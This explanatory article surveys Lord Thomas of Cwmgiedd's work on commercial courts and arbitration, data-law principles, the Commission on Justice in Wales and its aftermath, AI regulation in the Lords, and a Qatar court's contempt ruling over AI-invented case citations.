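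He was partly successful on section 45. The Law Commission recommended simpler applications to court on preliminary points of law, and Parliament agreed. If the arbitrators allow an application, the applicant no longer has to satisfy the court that a ruling is likely to save substantial costs. But a party still needs the consent of either the other parties or the arbitrators to apply.

Publishing more arbitration awards would be another way to bring the law into the open. Sir Bernard Rix, a retired appeal judge who had become an arbitrator, proposed this in 2015, with the parties' names disguised where necessary, and warned that commercial law was "going underground". Lord Neuberger took up the idea at London International Disputes Week in June 2026. He suggested that publication could help the law to develop and make awards more consistent, though SCC Online reported that he also worried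 about putting off parties who arbitrate for privacy. People could learn from published awards how arbitrators think, but the awards, unlike judgments, would bind only the parties.

### Courts that businesses would choose

Thomas could do more about the courts themselves, which businesses had deserted before. In 1891 Mr Justice Lawrance, a former MP who knew almost nothing about shipping law, spent 22 days hearing a dispute over a cargo of cotton and then forgot about it. When the parties complained, he gave a judgment with few reasons, and a barrister had to point out that he had missed a key issue. The scandal helped bring about the Commercial Court in 1895. By the mid-1950s that court had fewer than 50 cases a year, and the judge in charge warned that it was dying. Thomas told both stories to explain why the courts could not assume that businesses would keep using them.

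The Financial List, which opened in October 2015, was his main attempt to win some of it back. It takes financial disputes worth more than £50 million, and smaller ones that need expert knowledge or matter to the markets generally. Judges from the Commercial Court and the Chancery Division, which handles company and property disputes, share the work. People from the financial markets taught the judges intensively before it opened. Thomas wanted judges in other technical cases to have similar neutral help, either from briefing material or from an expert adviser sitting beside them. Lawyers have long resisted the idea because it gives them less control over what the judge hears.

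The Market Test Case Scheme began alongside the list. A court normally decides only disputes that have already arisen. Under the scheme, two sides with opposing interests can ask the court, before anyone has suffered a loss, to settle a legal question that worries people in the market. The court works from agreed facts as far as possible and gives an ordinary judgment, which serves as a precedent. Nobody had used the scheme when Gross spoke in May 2018.

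That changed in 2020, when thousands of businesses that had closed because of Covid-19 claimed on their insurance and many insurers refused to pay. In June the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, used the scheme to put a sample of policy wordings before the High Court. In January 2021, about seven months after the case began, the Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of the policyholders. The regulator estimated that the outcome could affect 370,000 of them.

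The insurers had relied on a 2010 ruling about a hotel in New Orleans damaged by Hurricane Katrina. That dispute began as an arbitration and reached the High Court on a section 69 appeal. Lord Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators, and Lord Hamblen was the judge who upheld their award. Both were now in the Supreme Court, where they concluded that they had been wrong and joined in overruling the decision. The case is a good example of what Thomas meant, because the appeal had made the arbitrators' reasoning public, so other lawyers could attack it and a higher court could correct it.

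He also wanted commercial courts in different countries to work together. At the turn of 2016 he wrote to their presidents and chief justices to suggest a forum, comparing them to central bankers, who cooperate on financial stability without giving up their independence. The courts compete for cases, but they all need the law to keep pace with business, and they all need other countries to enforce their judgments. Thomas invited about 23 states to the first meeting of the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, held in London in May 2017.

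Courts are at a disadvantage to arbitration because their judgments are harder to enforce abroad. Most countries have signed the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. No treaty on court judgments is as widely accepted. The forum has since published a guide to how its members enforce one another's money judgments, but the guide is not binding. The Hague Convention of 2019, which covers judgments, came into force for the United Kingdom in July 2025, but far fewer countries have joined it than the New York Convention.

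After leaving the bench, Thomas chaired the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of lawyers that looks for legal uncertainties in the financial markets and suggests how to remove them. It also runs seminars and writes briefing papers for judges. He also returned to work as an arbitrator. Although he had regretted that retired judges' awards were private, he had always accepted that many disputes belong in arbitration, and an arbitrator cannot normally publish an award unless the parties agree.

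### Rules for data

Courts can develop the law only when somebody brings them a case. In the 2017 lecture Thomas briefly raised an alternative under the heading "soft codes". The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes restatements that set out the principles behind decided cases. Thomas doubted that binding codes work well in commercial law. Restatements have no legal force, although courts often follow them.

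The European Law Institute (ELI), founded in 2011 and based in Vienna, does similar work in Europe, but it also drafts model rules and advises on legislation. Thomas was a founding member and became its First Vice-President in September 2021.

His main project there was the *ALI–ELI Principles for a Data Economy*, which the two institutes approved in 2021. Thomas chaired the project on the European side, and two professors, Neil Cohen and Christiane Wendehorst, led the drafting. Data fits badly into rules made for goods, because a seller of data can keep a copy and sell it again, and because several people may have helped to produce it. The Principles supply standard terms for data contracts, for use when the parties have not settled a point themselves. They also give rights to people who have no such contract.

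One of these rights concerns what the drafters called co-generated data. Suppose a farmer's tractor records the state of the soil and sends the readings to the manufacturer. Under the Principles, the farmer may have a right to see the readings or pass them to someone else, such as a rival supplier, because the farmer helped to generate them. This approach is more useful than asking who owns the readings. Whether the farmer has the right depends on how much the farmer contributed, why the farmer wants the data, what legitimate interests the manufacturer has in refusing, how unequal their bargaining power is, and the public interest. The farmer can claim a share of the profits only in exceptional cases. The rule is fair to both sides, but it involves so many factors that results would be hard to predict without a body of decided cases, which Thomas had said commercial law was short of.

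The European Union later chose a firmer rule. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected product is generally entitled to the data it generates and can have it sent to another company. The Act closely resembles the Principles, but they may not have influenced it, because the European Commission was already discussing rights in co-generated data in early 2020. The Principles have a clearer link to the work of the United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, which has been drafting standard rules for contracts to provide data and has cited the Principles in its working papers.

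## What has he done in Wales, Parliament and Qatar since 2017?

### The Commission on Justice in Wales

Thomas retired as Lord Chief Justice in October 2017. That December, Carwyn Jones, then First Minister of Wales, set up the Commission on Justice in Wales and made Thomas its chair. Scotland and Northern Ireland run their own courts, prisons and police, but ministers in London control those of England and Wales. An earlier commission under Paul Silk had recommended in 2014 that Wales take over policing and youth justice, but the UK government had not acted on this. *Getting it just right* (2020), from the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, described the new commission's task as "unfinished business" from Silk. In January 2018 Thomas also became Chancellor, or ceremonial head, of Aberystwyth University.

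The Commission had nine members, including lawyers, academics and a former chief constable, according to the BBC's *Justice powers for Wales urged by commission*. They received more than 200 written submissions, questioned 150 witnesses, and heard from the public and others at over 80 meetings and events. They also visited Scotland, Northern Ireland and several English cities for comparison. Their unanimous report, *Justice in Wales for the People of Wales* (2019), appeared that October with 78 recommendations.

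They concluded that the system was letting down the people of Wales. Spending on legal aid, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them, had fallen by 37% in real terms in Wales since 2011–12, compared with 28% in England. In some rural and former industrial areas, people struggled to find any legal advice. Wales also had one of the highest prison populations per head in Western Europe, perhaps the highest. Lord Thomas, their chairman, had co-signed the 2016 plan to manage with fewer court buildings, but they found that court closures had left many people with long journeys and that few were using video or other remote links instead.

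The Commission put total spending on justice for Wales at about £1,165 million in 2017–18, or £370 a person. The UK government supplied £723 million of this, a third less in real terms than in 2009–10. The Welsh Government and Welsh councils supplied the other 38%, although they had little say over how the system worked, and the Commission called this unsustainable. The 38% makes Wales look more unusual than it was, because most of it went on the police, and council tax also helps to fund the police in England.

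The Commission argued mainly against splitting responsibility between the UK and Welsh governments. Someone leaving prison in Swansea reports to a probation service run by the UK government, but also needs a home, a doctor and perhaps drug treatment, which are the Welsh Government's responsibility. No minister can move money from prison places to the housing or treatment that might keep people out of prison, and voters cannot easily tell whom to blame. The commissioners considered letting the Welsh Government run the services while Westminster kept making the law. They rejected this because a government that runs a policy also needs to control its budget and be able to change the legislation behind it.

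But England shared several of these failures. Legal aid had shrunk there too, and the commissioners acknowledged that English prisons had similar levels of self-harm and serious assault, even though a single government was responsible for everything in England. Devolution would let Welsh ministers make different choices, but they would still have to fund them.

The Commission's central recommendation was that the Welsh parliament should make the law on justice, including policing, prisons and sentencing, and that the funding should move to Cardiff too. Wales would have its own justice minister, High Court and Court of Appeal, and "the law of Wales" would become formally distinct from the law of England. Lawyers would still qualify to practise in both countries. Other proposals did not depend on full devolution. The Commission wanted more alternatives to prison for women, courts that deal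 with the addiction or other problem behind an offence, and a Law Council to promote the teaching of Welsh law. It also proposed raising the age of criminal responsibility from ten to at least 12.

### London's refusals

In January 2020 the justice minister Chris Philp said that the UK government had no plans to adopt the recommendations, according to a later article in the Law Gazette, the solicitors' magazine. The Ministry of Justice did not intend to publish a full response, because it had not commissioned the report.

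Philp objected partly because of the cost. The Law Gazette reported that he cited a Silk commission figure of about £100 million a year for a separate system. Wales would have to duplicate the ministry's work and its expensive new computers, and it had no women's prison and no prison for the most dangerous men. The Thomas Commission had estimated that 200 policy staff would cost £14 million, but that covers only a small part of what Philp was counting. The Commission had not produced a full price for its main proposal, which made the proposal easier to refuse.

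Philp also disputed Thomas's use of "jagged edge" to describe the mismatch between Welsh laws and an England-and-Wales justice system. In the debate covered by Local Government Lawyer's *Justice Minister resists calls for separate jurisdiction for Wales*, he said that many or most of the laws that apply in Wales still come from Westminster. This was a reasonable answer to the case for separate courts, but it did not address prisoners who need housing and medical care in Wales.

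The Labour government that took office in London in July 2024 was more accommodating, but only on particular services. In October, Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, told the Lords that devolving justice would go considerably further than Labour's manifesto (Hansard, 2024), which had promised only to explore devolving some services. Even that promise soon came into doubt, and Cambrian News' *Devolution of probation and youth justice to Wales stalled* described a UK minister appearing to "row back" on it.

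On 25 March 2026 the UK and Welsh governments agreed on youth justice. Wales would take over some responsibilities for funding local youth justice services and have more oversight of them, with new functions due to start in April 2027. The governments also promised a memorandum by the end of 2026 on closer work between probation and Welsh services, as Irranca-Davies set out for the Welsh Government in *Strengthening devolution* (2026).

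After the Senedd election that May, Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru, which favours Welsh independence, became First Minister. He asked for powers over justice and policing in his first official call with the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, according to *First Minister presses new Prime Minister for powers over policing* (2026). The early signs were encouraging. In August Burnham said he was open to discussing the police, and in November the Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, said there was "more to come" on devolution, with youth justice further ahead than policing (Mansfield, 2026, *Justice Secretary says there is 'more to come' on devolution to Wales*).

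Burnham's letter of 20 November refused both requests. He argued that Wales benefits from the expertise and resilience of a shared justice system, and that its police need specialist help from across the border. Talks on youth justice would continue (Marshall, 2026, *Burnham promised more power for Wales*). Ap Iorwerth accused him of showing more respect to the English regions than to Wales (Hughes, 2026, *Burnham accused of 'turning his back' on Wales over devolution row*). Laura McAllister, who had co-chaired a later commission that also recommended change, called the letter "so light on evidence". Her commission had examined the cross-border problems and reached a different conclusion from Burnham's (Marshall, 2026, *Burnham's letter refusing new powers for Wales is 'so light on evidence'*).

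On 1 December the Senedd voted by 50 to 32 to call for the devolution of justice, policing, rail infrastructure and the Crown Estate (Groves, 2026, *Senedd backs calls for further devolution of rail, justice and Crown Estate*). The vote changes nothing by itself because only Westminster can transfer these powers.

Smaller parts of Thomas's programme have made more progress. The Law Council of Wales began work in 2021, and the Ministry of Justice agreed to produce more separate figures for Wales. But by one tally, three of the 78 recommendations were achieved, 21 were partly achieved and 54 were not achieved. Most of the recommendations in the governance chapter, which contains the devolution proposals, were in the last group.

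Senedd Research's *Has Wales been given a route to devolved policing?* (2026) reports that a 2024 review found the cost of devolving the police was unknown and probably significant. Witnesses to a parliamentary inquiry did not argue that devolution would automatically cut crime. They thought results would also depend on prevention, investment and how well services worked together.

### A seat in the House of Lords

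Thomas had been a peer since 2013 but could not sit or vote in the House of Lords until he retired. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 bars serving judges from doing so, so that the people who apply the law do not also help to make it. Before the bar took effect in 2009, senior judges who were peers could speak in the House.

Thomas made his best-known contribution on artificial intelligence on 22 March 2024, in a debate on Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The Conservative government wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, coordinated by a unit inside a ministry. Holmes, a Conservative backbencher, proposed an AI Authority that would check for gaps in what those regulators covered, such as having no clear place to complain if software wrongly kept someone off a job shortlist. The Bill would also have written general principles into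 law, required companies to make someone responsible for AI, and made them label products that used it.

Thomas supported the Bill warmly and fitted eight points into about five minutes, as Hansard records. He thought people already agreed on four of them:

- The public needs fair standards on matters such as privacy, security and fraud, with a means of enforcing them. People should also be able to find out how an AI system reached a decision about them. With such standards, Britain would not need the European Union's elaborate regulation of individual products.
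- Standards should be consistent across markets. Nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made separate rules for separate trades, and he considered this a mistake.
- The law must leave room for innovation.
- British rules must work with those of other countries, as the recent legislation on electronic trade documents does.

He expected more resistance to the other four. The first was simplicity, because Parliament, he said, was making laws so complicated that they became unworkable. He could understand why innovators were horrified by the prospect of more. The second was that the work should be done openly, which ruled out a small team inside a ministry. The third, and most controversial, was that AI companies might regulate themselves, with the courts, Parliament and government behind them, as much of British industry had done in the 19th century. He admitted that events in the financial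 markets had given self-regulation a "shocking name". The fourth was that the regulator had to be independent, which he thought was compatible with self-regulation.

Thomas disliked the "vast empire" of the usual statutory regulator, yet he supported a Bill to create a statutory authority. Holmes's promise to keep the authority small eases this tension, but Thomas did not explain who would write the industry's rules or how a body could be independent of the companies it came from.

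Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, spoke next. She could not support the Bill because she did not want an AI authority. She preferred to strengthen existing regulators and require safety tests for the riskiest models. She feared that extensive rules would suit the largest technology companies, which could afford to comply and might influence the regulator, while smaller competitors struggled.

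Lord Vaizey, a former minister for the digital economy, generally favours regulation, but he also thought it was too early for a new regulator. He used Thomas's own account of the history to argue against the Bill, saying that the internet's technical standards had long been a matter of self-regulation and AI could develop largely in the same way. He was content with the government's approach, under which the main regulators already met in a joint forum, but Thomas regarded leaving those regulators in place as the government's "fundamental flaw".

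The Lords passed the Bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. A backbencher's bill rarely succeeds without government support, and this one has not become law.

### The court in Qatar

In Doha, Thomas has had more direct authority over AI as President of the Qatar International Court and Dispute Resolution Centre (QICDRC). The QICDRC consists of the QFC Court, which hears civil disputes from the Qatar Financial Centre, and a tribunal that deals with regulatory decisions. The Financial Centre is a business jurisdiction with its own commercial and employment rules, separate from ordinary Qatari law. Thomas succeeded Lord Phillips, another former Lord Chief Justice. The American Law Institute reported his swearing-in on 6 March 2019 in *Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd Appointed QICDRC President*. He still held the post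 in June 2026, when he issued new rules on claims that a defendant fails to answer (QICDRC, 2026).

In 2016 he had predicted that AI would forecast the results of cases better than leading barristers. A much more basic AI problem came before him in Qatar in *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025), in which a man was suing a company over his employment. On 29 September 2025 a lawyer practising in Dubai emailed the court to ask for more time to file the company's defence, because its principal, Usman Ali, was in hospital. The lawyer cited two decisions of the court that did not exist, *Al Khor International School v Gulf Contracting Co* and *Doha Bank v KPMG*.

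That afternoon the defendant's lawyer cited *Doha Bank v KPMG* again, this time to argue that the court had no power to hear the claim. The claimant, who had no lawyer, could not find the case, and early the next morning he asked the court to make the other side supply a proper reference. The court's registry ordered the lawyer to produce both decisions by four o'clock.

His explanations then changed several times. He first replied that he could not "presently" get copies of the judgments from the court's website, and asked the court to disregard them. The registry told him to produce them or explain himself in a signed witness statement. In it, he blamed copying errors, poor research and incomplete databases. When the registry asked where he had found the names, he sent screenshots of a Google search. He added that he had been helping Ali as a friend, late at night, while in India. The court's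 *Annual Review 2025* states that he admitted the cases came from Google's AI and that he had not checked them.

Thomas decided the matter alone on 12 November 2025. To find contempt, or a breach of the court's rule against giving it false or misleading information, he had to be satisfied that the lawyer had acted intentionally. The lawyer said he had acted inadvertently. Thomas answered that by the second half of 2025 no lawyer could doubt the need to check a case supplied by an AI system. Failing to check would ordinarily be reckless, meaning that the lawyer did not care whether the case was real. This lawyer had gone further by writing, when the registry challenged him, as though the judgments existed and he merely could not open them. He admitted the truth only after two more demands.

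The finding of intention therefore rests mainly on what the lawyer did after the claimant caught him. That is sensible, since someone who makes an innocent mistake usually admits it when challenged. The court also publishes all its decisions, which are few, on a free, searchable website. But Thomas called the conduct intentional without separating the original citations from the later evasions. A lawyer who cites an invented case and admits it at once might be guilty only of recklessness, and the judgment leaves some doubt about how this rule would apply to him.

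Thomas found the lawyer in contempt but did not fine him. He thought the apology and the publication of the judgment were penalty enough and would deter others. He also withheld the lawyer's name, "not without very considerable hesitation", and warned that anyone who revealed it would be in contempt. The legal profession in the Gulf states is small, so naming him would have been disproportionately harsh, and this was the court's first such case. QICDRC believes it was also the first in the Middle East and North Africa. Thomas made clear that the next offender could expect "public disgrace".

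The court had no specific rules on AI at the time, so Thomas published a draft with the judgment. He and Sir William Blair, who chairs the regulatory tribunal, issued the final version on 6 January 2026 as the *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In it they welcome AI as a way to cut costs. The direction applies to litigants and lawyers but does not cover judges' use of AI.

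Anyone who uses AI must check the facts and law it produces, and check every citation against the original source or a recognised legal database. They can enter confidential material only into private, secure systems. They do not have to disclose that they have used AI, but the court can ask them to identify the passages where they used it and explain, on oath if necessary, how they verified them. The accompanying *Practice Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* therefore advises them to keep records of their checks.

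The rules on evidence are stricter. Nobody may use AI to generate evidence, and a person drafting a witness statement must not rely on its output alone. The line between permissible help with a statement and generating evidence is not obvious. Anyone who submits pictures or sound that AI has created or enhanced must disclose this, and the court may exclude a suspected deepfake. QICDRC has since joined wider discussions of how technology is changing the way people create and present evidence, according to Zawya's *QICDRC participates in London International Disputes Week 2026*.

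If someone breaks the rules, the court can ignore the affected documents, order payment of costs, report a lawyer to a professional regulator or begin contempt proceedings. Thomas had said in his judgment that the direction's sanctions would include identifying the lawyer or law firm. The final text does not list this, although a judge could still name an offender in a published judgment.
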